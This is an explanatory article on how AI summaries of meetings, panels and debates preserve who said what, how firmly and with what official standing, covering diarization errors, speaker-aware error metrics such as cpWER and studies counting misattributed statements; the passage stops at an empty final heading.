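# Who said what, and how firmly: attribution, hedging and official standing in AI summaries of meetings, panels and debates

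## What must a summary of several speakers preserve?

Speech summarization uses software to condense talk into a shorter text that keeps the essential information. The survey *Summarizing Speech* (2025) lists meetings, interviews, customer-service calls, podcasts and lectures among its main uses. Developers now commonly build these systems on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A summary of a single author's text mostly has to get the content right. A summary of a meeting, panel or debate has to do more, because it covers several speakers who differ in how sure they are and in the authority with which they speak.

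### An invented panel

In this invented example, four people on a panel discuss the safety testing of AI products. A regulator opens by saying, "We have decided that developers must file incident reports from March." An engineer from one of the AI companies says, "Speaking only for myself, I'd guess we might ship in spring." A researcher says of a safety test that the companies use, "Our early results suggest the test misses about a third of failures." The moderator adds, "I've heard other labs see the same."

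A faithful summary might run to exactly fifty words:

> The regulator announced that developers must file incident reports from March. An engineer, speaking for herself, guessed that her company's product might ship in spring. A researcher said early results suggest that the test misses about a third of failures. The moderator had heard that other labs see the same.

Small edits are enough to spoil it. Each row below changes only the text shown and leaves the rest of the summary alone.

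| Fault | What changes | Words kept, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped speaker | "The moderator said early results suggest that the test misses about a third of failures. A researcher had heard that other labs see the same." | 50 |
| Missing speaker | The moderator's sentence disappears. | 40 |
| Dropped hedge | "A researcher said that the test misses about a third of failures." | 47 |
| Guess turned into policy | "An engineer announced on her company's behalf that its product might ship in spring." | 46 |

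All four versions still cover incident reports, a product date and a leaky test. The swap uses the same words in a different order, but a journalist who relied on it would ask the moderator for data that the moderator does not have. Without the moderator's sentence, readers would not learn that the trouble may extend beyond one lab. Without the hedge, a preliminary figure reads as a finding. A customer who read the last version might plan around a date that the company never gave.

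*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) measures the same effect in a toy debate about office spending. John wants more doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo would rather have pastries. Several summaries were scored with two standard measures: ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, and BERTScore, which compares words by meaning. On ROUGE-2, a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions got 0.58 and one that left Ringo out got 0.69, while a legitimate paraphrase got 0.07. BERTScore also put both faulty summaries (0.72 and 0.71) above the paraphrase (0.62). A three-line example proves little about real debates, but in this one, scoring the summary separately for each speaker corrected the ranking. The faulty versions fell to 0.50 and 0.51, below the paraphrase at 0.56.

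### Attribution, expressed certainty and standing

Attribution links a statement in a summary to the person or body that made it. Misattribution credits a statement to someone who did not make it, which can record another person's view as theirs. Omission leaves out a speaker or a contribution altogether, so that the speaker's view is missing from the record.

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds about a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Speakers lower it with hedges, which are words or phrases such as "may", "I think" or "early results suggest". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, treat it as a quantity *c* between 0 and 1 and define the change that a rewrite makes as

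*δ* = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(source).

A *δ* of zero means that the rewrite preserved the certainty of the source. A positive *δ* is certainty inflation, meaning that the rewrite sounds surer than its source, as when "X may cause Y" becomes "X causes Y". The measure is imprecise. When 129 people judged which of two texts sounded surer, their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Belem and colleagues also worked with single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. The definition can be applied to a panel one statement at a time, since each speaker starts from a different level of confidence.

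A summary has to report how sure a speaker sounded, which is easily confused with whether the claim is true. If a full study later confirms that the test misses a third of failures, the version without the hedge will be true, but it will still misreport the researcher, who had only early results that day. Expressed certainty also differs from calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they give a 70% chance of rain, and the same idea applies to the probabilities that a language model assigns to its own answers. A model could be perfectly calibrated and still delete the engineer's "might". The summary should keep that word however good or bad she is at guessing launch dates.

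A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is correct. The sentence "the moderator had heard that other labs see the same" is faithful even if the rumour is false. A summarizer that silently corrected the rumour would describe the labs more accurately, but its summary would be less faithful to the panel.

Standing is whether a speaker is giving an official position, a personal opinion, speculation or a report of what others said. *FactAppeal* (Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav, 2025) annotates something close to this in 3,226 sentences from news articles, marking the claim, its source and the source's title or office separately. It also sorts sources into types, including officials, experts, witnesses and earlier news reports. Officials get their own type because they have the power to change the facts under discussion. The regulator's announcement does this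 by creating a duty to report from March, whereas the researcher's statements have no effect on which failures the test misses. In another of the paper's examples, the Associated Press reports what a crew member's brother told a television channel. The moderator also passes on what others said, but doesn't name the labs, so the listener cannot check with them.

The news scheme doesn't fully capture standing, because it classifies only who the source is. The engineer would presumably fall into the same category whether she spoke for herself or for her company. Panelists often switch between those roles, sometimes within a sentence.

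A summary can get attribution, certainty or standing wrong while getting the other two right, because different words express each one. The subject of the sentence usually gives the attribution ("a researcher"). A modal verb or an introductory phrase shows the certainty ("might", "early results suggest"), and a reporting verb or an aside shows the standing ("announced", "speaking for herself"). For example, the swapped summary above keeps every hedge, the one without the hedge still names the right researcher, and the one with the invented company policy still names the engineer and keeps her "might". A single edit can also cause two errors, as when replacing "an engineer" with "the company" makes both the speaker and the standing wrong.

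Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) make a similar separation in *DIAL-SUMMER*. Their list of ten kinds of error in dialogue summaries has separate entries for speaker misattribution, missed turns and changed meaning, which includes exaggeration. None of the ten distinguishes a personal remark from an official one, perhaps because the researchers applied the list to chats between one person and an AI assistant, where nobody holds an office.

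### How a language model writes a summary

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from previous words. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) In their example, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller values to other words. The program picks one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. To get a summary, a user supplies the transcript with an instruction to summarize it, and the model predicts each new word from that text and the summary so far.

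After writing "A researcher said", a language model might continue with "early results suggest" or "that the test misses". Both are good English and would pass for a summary. Further training on instructions and answers makes useful continuations more likely, but the basic procedure has no separate step for copying names and hedges from the transcript or checking them against it.

An older approach is the extractive summary, which copies sentences or phrases from the source, while an abstractive summary rephrases the source in new words. Copying often preserves hedges, since the researcher's own sentence includes "early results suggest", but it less reliably preserves who or what a sentence is about. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, asked people to check 1,600 extractive news summaries produced by 16 systems, and 30% had at least one misleading feature. The most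 common was a pronoun or similar phrase with no clear referent. If the source has Jack eating an orange and John eating an apple, the summary "He eats an apple" can mislead a reader who doesn't know that "he" is John.

The invented panel has the same problem. If a summary copies the engineer's and moderator's sentences but skips the researcher's, the result is "Speaking only for myself, I'd guess we might ship in spring. I've heard other labs see the same." Every word is authentic, but the rumour is now about launch dates, and the two sentences seem to come from one person. A conversation also lacks the single narrator who holds together sentences copied from a news article. Abstractive methods now dominate speech summarization, and *Summarizing Speech* notes that people tend to prefer their output.

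### From "I" to "she said"

The documents that summarization researchers studied first, such as news stories, were mostly in the third person. Dialogue consists of first-person utterances by different speakers, and *Taxonomy of Abstractive Dialogue Summarization* (2022) lists this difference first. An abstractive summarizer of dialogue therefore has to change the grammatical person as well as shorten the text.

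In *He Said, She Said*, Bertsch, Neubig and Gormley (2022) studied that change separately from shortening. Their annotators rewrote simulated text-message conversations line by line in the third person. They had to work out whom each pronoun meant, rebuild the grammar, make the language formal and assign emotions and opinions to the person who held them. They also had to choose a suitable verb of speaking. For Jamie's "you're sure you need a new one?", they wrote that Jamie *asked*, and for the follow-up, "I mean you can buy a second hand one", that Jamie *clarified*. Laura's noncommittal "could be" became "Laura says that's possible."

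"We" was particularly difficult because it can mean everyone present, some of them, or the speaker and somebody who is not in the room. Where the annotators could not tell, they wrote "Laura and others". By contrast, a model that saw only one line at a time invented a name, rewriting a question addressed to Amanda as a question to "John". These were casual written chats, which are much tidier than a panel, and "we" is harder to interpret when speakers belong to institutions. The regulator's "we have decided" commits an agency, but the engineer's "we might ship" refers to a company that she has just said she is not speaking for. A summarizer that replaces each "we" with the speaker's employer identifies the right organization but wrongly presents the engineer's remark as her company's position.

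A summary can also change what a speaker meant by leaving out the verb of speaking. *Summaries, Highlights, and Action items* (2023) describes a meeting-recap system, tested with seven Microsoft employees, that picks out important utterances and rephrases them in the third person. In its example, Serena's promise "I will finish this by Friday" becomes "Serena will finish the slides by Friday." The rewrite is more useful out of context because it names the slides, but it turns her promise into the narrator's prediction, an error that Ramnath and colleagues call viewpoint distortion. Unlike "Serena said she would finish," the rewrite becomes false if she misses the deadline.

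For every sentence, the summarizer has to decide who made the statement and what kind of act it was, and no verb is neutral. "Said" is the mildest, but using it for the regulator hides the fact that the statement was a binding decision. "Announced" suits the regulator but misrepresents what the engineer did. "Confirmed" would wrongly present the moderator as a second source.

Such wording can also affect AI systems that read the text. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) gave language models new information, either stated outright or recast as "Someone said that ...", and measured how far their probability estimates moved. In the three set-ups tested, the recast version moved the estimates 2.0, 4.8 and 5.4 points less in the expected direction. These differences are modest, and two are below the paper's five-point threshold for the smallest effect of interest. The test also used an anonymous "someone",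 which is closer to the moderator's unnamed labs than to a regulator.

### From recording to reader

Usually, speech-recognition software turns a recording into a transcript, diarization software divides the talk by speaker and labels it, and a language model writes the summary last. Some newer systems go straight from audio to summary, but the step-by-step arrangement is still common, and *Summarizing Speech* points out that it often loses intonation and emphasis.

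Speaker labels contain very little information. In the meeting-transcription tests that *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) reviews, the summarizer received a transcript that labelled whoever spoke first "speaker 1", the next person "speaker 2", and so on. Names and offices must come from another source, perhaps the moderator's introductions or a list of participants. Without them, "speaker 1 said that developers must file incident reports" attributes the statement to a speaker but doesn't show that speaker's official standing. Even a correct name doesn't establish someone's standing for the whole meeting. *CADS* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024), a review of 133 papers on dialogue summarization, counts speakers among the field's six core challenges, partly because roles change with the topic. For example, an engineer who begins by speaking for herself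 may be stating company policy twenty minutes later, under the same label.

*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* notes that a language model can sometimes use context to repair errors made earlier in the process, such as a sentence labelled with the wrong speaker. The model has much less to work with when a speaker's doubtful tone of voice never reached the transcript.

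## What is lost before the summarizer reads the transcript?

A summarizer that works from a transcript inherits the transcript's mistakes about who spoke. These mistakes can arise when software divides the recording by speaker or matches voices to names.

### How a recording becomes a labelled transcript

The speech recognizer records each word and when it was spoken. Diarization uses the same audio to work out who spoke when. A typical program cuts the recording into short stretches and computes a speaker embedding for each, a list of numbers that is similar for clips of the same voice. It groups stretches with similar embeddings and labels the groups "speaker 1", "speaker 2" and so on. Then it matches the words to the stretches by time, so every word gets a speaker label.

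Some systems first divide the audio by speaker (diarization) and then transcribe each person's audio separately, which can cut off words at the boundaries between segments, as Vispute, Mishra and Saxena explain in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026). Others use one model for both diarization and transcription.

To attach names to voices, a program compares each voice with stored samples, called voiceprints. Participants may record a few seconds of speech beforehand. The program may instead collect samples as it goes, but then it can only recognize a returning voice, not name it.

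Diarization is usually scored by the diarization error rate, which adds up missed speech, speech reported where there was none, and speech attributed to the wrong person, as a share of speaking time. Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diarization Models*, tested five systems on 196.6 hours of audio in five languages, and the best had an error rate of 11.2%. Missed speech was the main cause of error, followed by confusion between speakers.

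### Overlap, short turns, shared microphones and accents

Software has the most trouble telling who is speaking when people talk over each other. *MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current systems on 32.7 hours of meetings, podcasts, dinner parties and other conversations. For utterances that other voices covered for at least half their length, the share credited to the wrong speaker was 4.2 to 19.1 percentage points higher than for utterances in the same recordings that nobody talked over. The systems detected most of the overlapped speech, labelling 71% to 93% of it with at least one speaker, but they labelled only 31% to 63% with the right one.

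Errors in overlapping speech are also hard to fix. *Speech Language Models for Full-Meeting Speaker Diarization* (2026) describes a system that, after extra processing to link each person's turns, had an error rate of 12.26% where one person spoke and 46.01% where several did. *Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization* (2026) reports eleven attempts to recover overlapped speech in AMI, a standard set of recorded meetings. None lowered the error, because the program chose the right second speaker only about 15% to 17% of the time.

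How much this matters for a panel depends on how often the panelists interrupt each other. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* reviews CHiME-7 and CHiME-8, two public competitions in transcribing conversations from distant microphones. In their test recordings, overlapping speech took up about 30% of the office meetings and 14% of the two-person interviews. A well-moderated panel is probably closer to the interviews, and a heated debate to the meetings.

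Short turns tend to be merged into longer ones. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) gives an example from AMI. One person offers to explain something, a second says "Yeah", a third asks whether the code has notes in it, and the first person answers. The software merged all four turns into one and attributed it to the person who had said only "Yeah".

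He, Zi and colleagues also measured this effect. Near a change of speaker, the share of utterances credited to the wrong person rose by 1.5 to 4.2 points in all seven systems, with no significant change in how well they recognized the words. Systems also miss some short turns entirely. In *Indic DiarBench* (2026), a test on Indian languages, Google's Gemini 3 Pro missed 41.7% of the speech, partly because it skipped short utterances such as affirmations and interjections. A skipped affirmation can be an official statement, for example if the regulator on the invented panel answers "yes" when asked whether the March date is final.

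A shared microphone makes it harder to attribute speech. When each participant joins a call from a separate device, the software can identify speakers by device, but with one microphone it has to rely on their voices. He, Zi and colleagues found that the more alike two speakers' voices were, the more words the systems attributed to the wrong one, even when nobody was talking over anyone else. The correlations were modest, between 0.25 and 0.32. Panelists often have their own microphones, but that only helps if the recording keeps the channels separate.

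Background noise mostly causes errors in the words. He, Zi and colleagues found that in stretches with one speaker and no change of turn nearby, poor sound raised word errors in all seven systems but had little relation to wrong speaker labels. Over a whole meeting, noise can still lead a program to group different people's voices together. When Vispute and colleagues added noise to office recordings, the share of groups in which the best diarization program had mixed two or more people rose from 1.7% to 11.2%.

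The evidence on accents also concerns word recognition. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) cites earlier research in which recognizers made fewer errors on American and Canadian English than on non-native accents, and *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness* (2025) cites similar gaps between first- and second-language speakers. Recognizers may therefore miss more of what accented speakers say, including a quiet "might", but these findings don't show that those speakers get the wrong label more often. In a small trial by He, Guan and colleagues, the recognizer often got non-English names wrong, which made it harder to tell the system who had spoken.

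### Word error rate and cpWER

Word error rate (WER) compares a transcript with a correct reference. It counts the substituted words *S*, the deleted words *D* and the inserted words *I*, and divides by the number of words *N* in the reference:

*WER* = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

The formula ignores speakers, but a variant called concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate (cpWER) takes them into account. It strings together everything each person said, does the same for each speaker label in the transcript, and pairs people with labels in whichever way gives the fewest errors. Then it applies the same formula to each pair and adds up the results.

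Suppose Ann and Ben speak 50 words each. The software recognizes every word, but attributes one of Ann's 10-word sentences to Ben. The word error rate is 0%, but cpWER counts 10 deletions from Ann's text and 10 insertions in Ben's. That is 20 errors over 100 words, or 20%. Because each misattributed word counts twice, cpWER can exceed 100%.

*Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) proposes a version of cpWER that corrects wrong speaker labels before counting errors, to show how much of the original score comes from the labels. In the Ann and Ben example, no errors remain after the correction, so the labels account for all 20 points.

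Both measures treat all words alike. Moving the 10 words "We have decided that developers must file reports from March" from a regulator to an engineer would add exactly as much error as moving 10 words about the coffee. cpWER also doesn't check names. An otherwise correct transcript that called Ann "Ben" and Ben "Ann" throughout would score 0% error, because cpWER uses whichever pairing of labels and speakers gives the lowest error.

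### Keeping one identity across meetings

Pairing labels with people afresh for each recording matters more when a system has to follow the same people through several meetings. Vispute and colleagues therefore used a stricter measure, speaker-identified cpWER (SI-cpWER), which pairs people with labels once for the whole collection of recordings. Suppose Ann and Ben meet again and speak another 50 words each, and the transcripts of both meetings are perfect except that Ben is "speaker 2" in the first and "speaker 3" in the second. cpWER is 0% for each meeting. Under SI-cpWER, Ben can keep only one label, so his words in the other meeting count as 50 deletions and 50 insertions, which makes 100 errors over 200 words, or 50%.

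The researchers tested eight systems on three sets of recordings, using audio from a single microphone. The first set had 129 office meetings with 12 people in total, the second had the same meetings with added noise, and the third had two long dinner parties cut into five-minute pieces. No system had voice samples at the start. Five of the systems each combined a commercial transcription service with the same voiceprint service, which two open research systems, SE-DiCoW and WhisperX, also used. The eighth, ThyVoice, was the researchers' own. The error rates below are averages over the three sets, except in the last column, which covers only the office meetings without added noise.

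| System | cpWER (%) | SI-cpWER (%) | Identities created for 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThyVoice | 46.9 | 47.1 | 14 |
| ElevenLabs | 40.5 | 54.8 | 14–16 |
| SE-DiCoW | 41.9 | 55.2 | 24 |
| PyannoteAI | 49.6 | 59.8 | 75 |
| AssemblyAI | 50.8 | 61.3 | 14 |
| WhisperX | 59.2 | 67.3 | 20 |
| OpenAI | 60.8 | 72.5 | 71 |
| Deepgram | 72.7 | 76.0 | 26 |

ElevenLabs ranks first when each recording is scored separately. When each person must keep the same identity across recordings, the researchers' own system, ThyVoice, moves from third to first, while the other seven systems stay in the same order.

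Most of ThyVoice's margin comes from the dinner parties, where the requirement to keep one identity for each speaker added 30.0 points to ElevenLabs's error and 1.5 to ThyVoice's. On the clean office meetings, SE-DiCoW had the lowest error, at 32.2%, but its training data included recordings from the same project. ThyVoice had 34.9% error on those meetings, and ElevenLabs averaged 36.1% over three runs that ranged from 34.6% to 37.6%, so the gap between ThyVoice and ElevenLabs could be chance.

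The finding that systems lose track of speakers' identities between recordings is better supported than the ranking, since SI-cpWER was higher than cpWER for every system on average. Overlapping speech appears to be one reason. In a test on 20 of the meetings, Vispute and colleagues let ThyVoice use overlapped speech when it made and matched voiceprints. Its cpWER hardly changed (42.5% to 42.9%), but its SI-cpWER rose from 41.4% to 67.8%. A voiceprint that contains two voices presumably works poorly for recognizing either person later. The meetings were separate sessions that the researchers fed in one after another, so the test can't show what happens when colleagues meet every week for a year.

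A system may tell speakers apart consistently and still not know their names. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tested naming with artificial meetings, scripted by language models and read by synthetic voices. The researchers, who work at Otter.ai, a company that sells meeting notes, asked OpenAI's and Google's models to list the tasks agreed in 238 meetings and the person responsible for each. With only the audio, OpenAI's models scored 0.485 out of 1 for naming the right person, with credit for partly correct names. Google's scored 0.069 without such credit, so the two figures aren't comparable.

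Giving the models their own notes on earlier meetings made almost no difference. Voice samples, name lists, slides and emails raised the scores to 0.690 and 0.630. In one case, OpenAI's models wrote "Bevan" from the audio alone, "Devin" with the earlier notes, and the correct "Devon Ashby" only with all the materials. A conference organizer who supplies a list of panelists might get a similar benefit, though real speech is messier than these recordings. Roughly a third of the tasks still had the wrong owner.

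### How much does the summarizer repair?

The CHiME organizers tested whether better transcripts led to better summaries. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, each team's transcripts of office meetings about six minutes long. They asked for summaries of about 200 words that made clear who said what. They scored the summaries with standard word-overlap measures and two automatic evaluators. One of the evaluators, G-Eval, is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

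Summaries made from transcripts with error rates over 50% scored roughly as well as those made from the best transcripts, which had an error rate of about 11% on a version of cpWER that also checks timing. Most differences in summary scores between teams were within the margin of error. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* concludes that language models are remarkably good at recovering from transcription errors.

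That conclusion is better supported for content than for attribution. The organizers also deliberately damaged correct transcripts. They deleted half the words at random in one version, gave every utterance a random speaker label in another, and did both in a third. They report an appreciable drop in scores only for the two versions with missing words. Yet the random labels had an error rate of 114%, and no summarizer could have worked out from them which remarks belonged to "speaker 3". Summaries made from them must have credited many statements to the wrong person or avoided saying who made them, but the scores barely reflected either fault.

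The organizers also made the summarizer's task easier by renumbering each team's speakers beforehand to match the correct transcript as closely as possible, and by not requiring anyone to supply real names. In early trials without the explicit instruction about speakers, the summaries were so generic that their scores had no appreciable relation to transcript quality.

Context contains some clues about speakers. *Voices as Handles* (2026) removed the speaker labels from 120 dialogues, kept the breaks between turns, and asked a recent OpenAI model how many people were talking. The model was exactly right for about 34% of the dialogues and within one person for 72%. But counting people is easier than working out who said what. *From Who Said What to Who They Are* (2025) found that letting a language model settle disputed labels from context increased the confusion between speakers. The model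 helped when its answer was used only if it was highly confident, and then only as one of three votes.

A French study is less encouraging. In *Can Small-Scale LLMs Balance Content Accuracy and Speaker Faithfulness*, Abrougui, Lechien and colleagues (2026) degraded manual transcripts of political debates to resemble the output of their company's speech recognizer. They removed the speaker labels, punctuation and capital letters, ran the turns together, garbled some words and put some passages out of order. They then had four language models summarize the transcripts, choosing small models because their company couldn't send confidential recordings to an outside service.

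The damage clearly lowered the BERTScores of the two strongest models, from 72.7 to 64.6 for Mistral-7B and from 66.3 to 55.1 for a small DeepSeek model. The researchers then checked whether summaries identified every participant. The DeepSeek model, after extra training on undamaged debates, did so for 48.3% of the debates. Mistral, instructed to work step by step, did so for 17.2%, and in about as many cases its summary focused on a single participant. Mistral invented 73.1% of the people its summaries named, and DeepSeek invented 5.6%. On five real debates from the company, the DeepSeek model sometimes attributed quotations to politicians who appeared only in its training data.

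The two studies differ on how robust summaries are in general. The models may explain much of the difference, since Gemini 2.0 Flash is far more capable than the small models in the French study. The French transcripts also lost their labels, punctuation and order all at once, while the CHiME transcripts always had separate, labelled turns.

The results don't really conflict on attribution. The CHiME organizers never counted wrongly credited statements, and the French researchers counted names but didn't test the loss of speaker labels separately from that of punctuation. A capable model can apparently write a good account of a meeting from a bad transcript, but neither study shows that it can restore the right names, or how many wrong labels become wrong names in a summary. Vispute and colleagues leave the latter question for future research.

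### Correcting the labels during the meeting

The people in a meeting know who said what, and He, Guan and colleagues built a system that lets them correct the speaker labels during the conversation. Each participant first records a few seconds of speech. As the meeting proceeds, a language model shows a short running summary of who contributed what. If the summary credits Sara with a point that Rosa made, anyone can say, "Hey Cobi, it wasn't Sara who mentioned overfitting; it was Rosa." A language model then finds the passage and changes its label, and the system may also keep the audio of that passage as a new sample of Rosa's voice.

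On 16 AMI meetings, the full system cut the diarization error rate from 36.3% to 24.7%, and the part due to wrong speakers from 22.1% to 10.4%. An automatic step that splits merged turns had already brought the wrong-speaker part down to 17.3% without human help. Relabelling the disputed passages in the transcript did not lower it further, leaving it at 17.7%. Nearly all the further gain came from using the corrected clips as voice samples, which prevented later mistakes.

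These figures come from a simulation in which a language model with access to the correct transcript stood in for the participants. It issued about three corrections per speaker per meeting, and in a check on other AMI meetings, 78.9% of its corrections were accurate. The scoring also excluded overlapping speech, where speaker labels are least accurate.

The only live trial involved three of the researchers. They made 13 corrections in about 51 minutes, of which the system detected nine, and a typical correction took 18.5 seconds. That might be acceptable in a small working meeting, but panelists probably wouldn't stop to make corrections in front of an audience. A moderator or note-taker could perhaps type them instead.

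Participants also see only the summary. He, Guan and colleagues found that even strong language models sometimes made mistakes when summarizing a correct transcript, so a participant who objects to such a mistake may change a label that was right.

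## How often do summaries credit the wrong speaker?

A language model can credit a statement to the wrong person in a summary even when the transcript labels every speaker correctly. The error rate depends on the model and on what researchers count. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tested three OpenAI models on questions about real meetings. Their results imply that the weakest model named the wrong speaker in about 3% of its answers and the strongest in about 0.6%. Studies that count whole summaries, mostly written by older models, report rates from 9% to 40%, though these rates often include other errors.

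### Why correct labels are not enough

A speaker label identifies who spoke, but the claim, proposal or experience they describe is sometimes someone else's. The summarizer also has to work out whose it is.

Summaries can credit the wrong speaker when one person reports what another said or felt. Suppose the moderator of the invented panel says, "The regulator told me last year that this test was fine." If the summary reads "The regulator said the test was fine," readers will assume the regulator said so on the panel. Doctors have the same trouble with ambient scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the clinical note. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, an observation and interview study, a clinician recalls a man who mentioned that his wife's leg also hurt. The scribe put the leg pain in the husband's note. Participants said such mix-ups occurred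 even when the software had separated the voices correctly.

A statement can also be spread over two turns. If the moderator asks, "So developers must report from March?" and the regulator answers "Yes," the regulator has made a commitment in the moderator's words. If an engineer suggests publishing the test and a researcher replies, "Good idea, let's do that," a summary could easily present the idea as the researcher's. Ramnath and colleagues illustrate the error with a chat in which an AI assistant finds a recipe and the user says it sounds "very yummy". The faulty summary attributes that opinion to the assistant. According to the review *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a clinician's question can turn into a fact that the patient supposedly reported.

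Summaries also get pronouns wrong. *Summaries, Highlights, and Action items* describes a Microsoft trial in which four of the seven users saw their own names with the wrong pronoun. This happened more often with non-Western names. Some users thought it was minor, and others felt uncomfortable. A wrong pronoun can also credit a statement to the wrong person. If Priya proposed a budget cut and the summary says "Priya and Tom discussed the budget, and he proposed a cut," readers will credit Tom.

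People with similar roles are easy to confuse because they say similar things. The four-person teams in the AMI design meetings include both an industrial designer and a user-interface designer, and either might comment on the buttons. In *What's Wrong?*, Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024) used GPT-4 to look for reference errors in meeting summaries. GPT-4's false alarms typically came from loosely structured conversations in which several people mentioned similar information. A panel of four AI researchers would probably be harder to summarize than one with a regulator, an engineer, a researcher and a moderator.

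Long transcripts make it harder to credit the right speaker. Many of the studies below use QMSum, a collection of 232 product-design, research and parliamentary meetings that average about 9,000 words and 557 turns, so a proposal and its acceptance may be far apart. Some earlier models could not process a whole transcript at once, so researchers split it into chunks, and a chunk that begins with "I agree with her" does not show whose idea it was. Models that process the full transcript avoid that problem but still have to connect related turns.

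### What the earlier studies counted

In 2020, Chen and Yang published an influential list of errors in dialogue summaries and related them to the features that make dialogue difficult. Later researchers adopted several of their categories, including missing information, redundancy, incorrect reasoning and "wrong references". For TofuEval, published in 2024, Tang and colleagues had people label errors in summaries of media interviews and city-council meetings, and found that summaries by language models often contained errors. One of their categories, entity misreferencing, covers mistakes about who or what a statement concerns, so it is broader than crediting the wrong speaker.

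Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024), in *What's under the hood*, used a longer list of eight error types to assess meeting summaries. Five models each summarized 35 QMSum meetings, and four graduate students checked the resulting 175 summaries, spending about 43 minutes on each summary. The category "wrong references" covers statements, opinions or actions credited to the wrong participant, and also cases where the summary doesn't mention the participant at all.

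The annotators found wrong references in three of the 35 summaries by GPT-3.5 (9%) and in three by Zephyr, a small open model. Among three older models built for long documents, LED and DialogLED had four each (11%) and Pegasus-X had 14 (40%). The low figures may partly reflect how little these summaries contain about individuals. QMSum's human-written summaries average only about 70 words, and a sentence such as "the team discussed the remote control" doesn't attribute anything to a particular speaker.

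The researchers also looked for meeting features that went with each type of error. For GPT-3.5 and Zephyr, they linked wrong references to informal spoken language, quick changes of speaker and long stretches with little important content. This fits the mechanisms above, but it rests on six faulty summaries out of 70. They found no link for the three older models.

In *What's Wrong?*, Kirstein and colleagues assembled 200 meeting summaries and revised the list to nine kinds of error. The category closest to crediting the wrong speaker is now "coreference", which includes misattributed statements, unresolved references to a person or thing, and missing but necessary mentions. It applied to 38 summaries, or 19%. That figure combines five models, including GPT-3.5 and Microsoft's small Phi-3 mini. The set also includes 31 error-free summaries that the researchers added as controls, and without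 them the share is 22.5%.

Neither study shows how many of these errors were misattributions, because both group misattributions with missing names. Readers who want to know whether a quotation belongs to the right person need separate counts.

### DIAL-SUMMER

Ramnath and colleagues made that separation in *DIAL-SUMMER*. They present their speaker and turn errors as new categories, a slight overstatement because the 2024 meeting studies already included misattribution in their definitions. Their list of errors has two levels, one for whole turns and speakers and one for the details inside a turn.

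| Level | Error | What goes wrong in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Wrong turn sequence | Turns appear in the wrong order |
| Dialogue | Missed turn | A whole turn is absent |
| Dialogue | Speaker misattribution | Speakers trade places, or a reference points to the wrong one |
| Dialogue | Speaker identity bias | The text assumes a speaker's gender, race or similar |
| Dialogue | Viewpoint distortion | Something a speaker said appears as fact |
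| Within a turn | Wrong linking | Details attach to the wrong things, as when "roasted beets and potato salad" becomes roasted potato and beet salad |
| Within a turn | Changed meaning | A word or phrase changes the sense, as when mushroom becomes tofu or a question becomes a statement |
| Within a turn | Extrinsic conversation | A speaker "says" something that nobody said |
| Within a turn | Extrinsic context | The text adds an explanation, such as that the user was probably hungry |
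| Within a turn | Missed conversation | Any detail at all is absent |

The researchers selected 200 conversations between a person and an AI assistant from a public dataset by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. The conversations included casual chat, requests for information and decisions, and each had at least four turns. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, wrote the summaries, always choosing the most probable next word. The researchers instructed it to write a clear, concise and faithful paragraph covering all the key topics, and gave it two worked examples. They did not ask it to make errors, so the errors in the summaries occurred naturally.

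Experienced in-house annotators then checked the summaries, two for each kind of error in each summary. They marked whether the error was present, gave a reason and identified the sentences concerned. The researchers settled disagreements and removed eight poor-quality conversations, which left 192 conversations and 835 summary sentences.

Hallucinations, meaning content that the conversation did not support, appeared in 70.3% of the summaries. Most concerned details within a turn. Only 24% of summaries (46 of 192) had one at the level of speakers and turns. No summary showed speaker identity bias, so these errors were either swapped speakers or turns in the wrong order, and 24% is the upper limit for summaries that swapped speakers. Affected summaries had about one such sentence on average, so at most about 5.5% of all summary sentences credited the wrong speaker.

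The swaps occurred mostly in the middle of the summary, whereas invented conversation and explanations clustered at the end. Swaps scattered at random would often land in the middle too, because the summaries averaged a little over four sentences, and the second and third sentences of a four-sentence summary make up half the text.

A summary can also misrepresent a speaker by putting turns in the wrong order, even when every name is right. In one conversation, a user asked for fun shows to watch in the morning, and the assistant's suggestions included the sitcom *Last Man Standing*. The user then explained that they meant talk shows and other programmes made for the morning. The summary put that requirement into the original question, so the assistant appeared to have ignored it. In a panel summary, the same error could make a speaker seem to have dodged a question that was asked only later.

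These conversations have only two parties, who take turns and have very different jobs. They are labelled "Human" and "Assistant", so there are no names to confuse. A panel has more speakers, often in similar roles, which should make misattribution more likely. But a stronger model than Llama-3.3 would probably make fewer mistakes. The 24% ceiling therefore can't serve as an estimate for panels.

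### Recent models on real meetings

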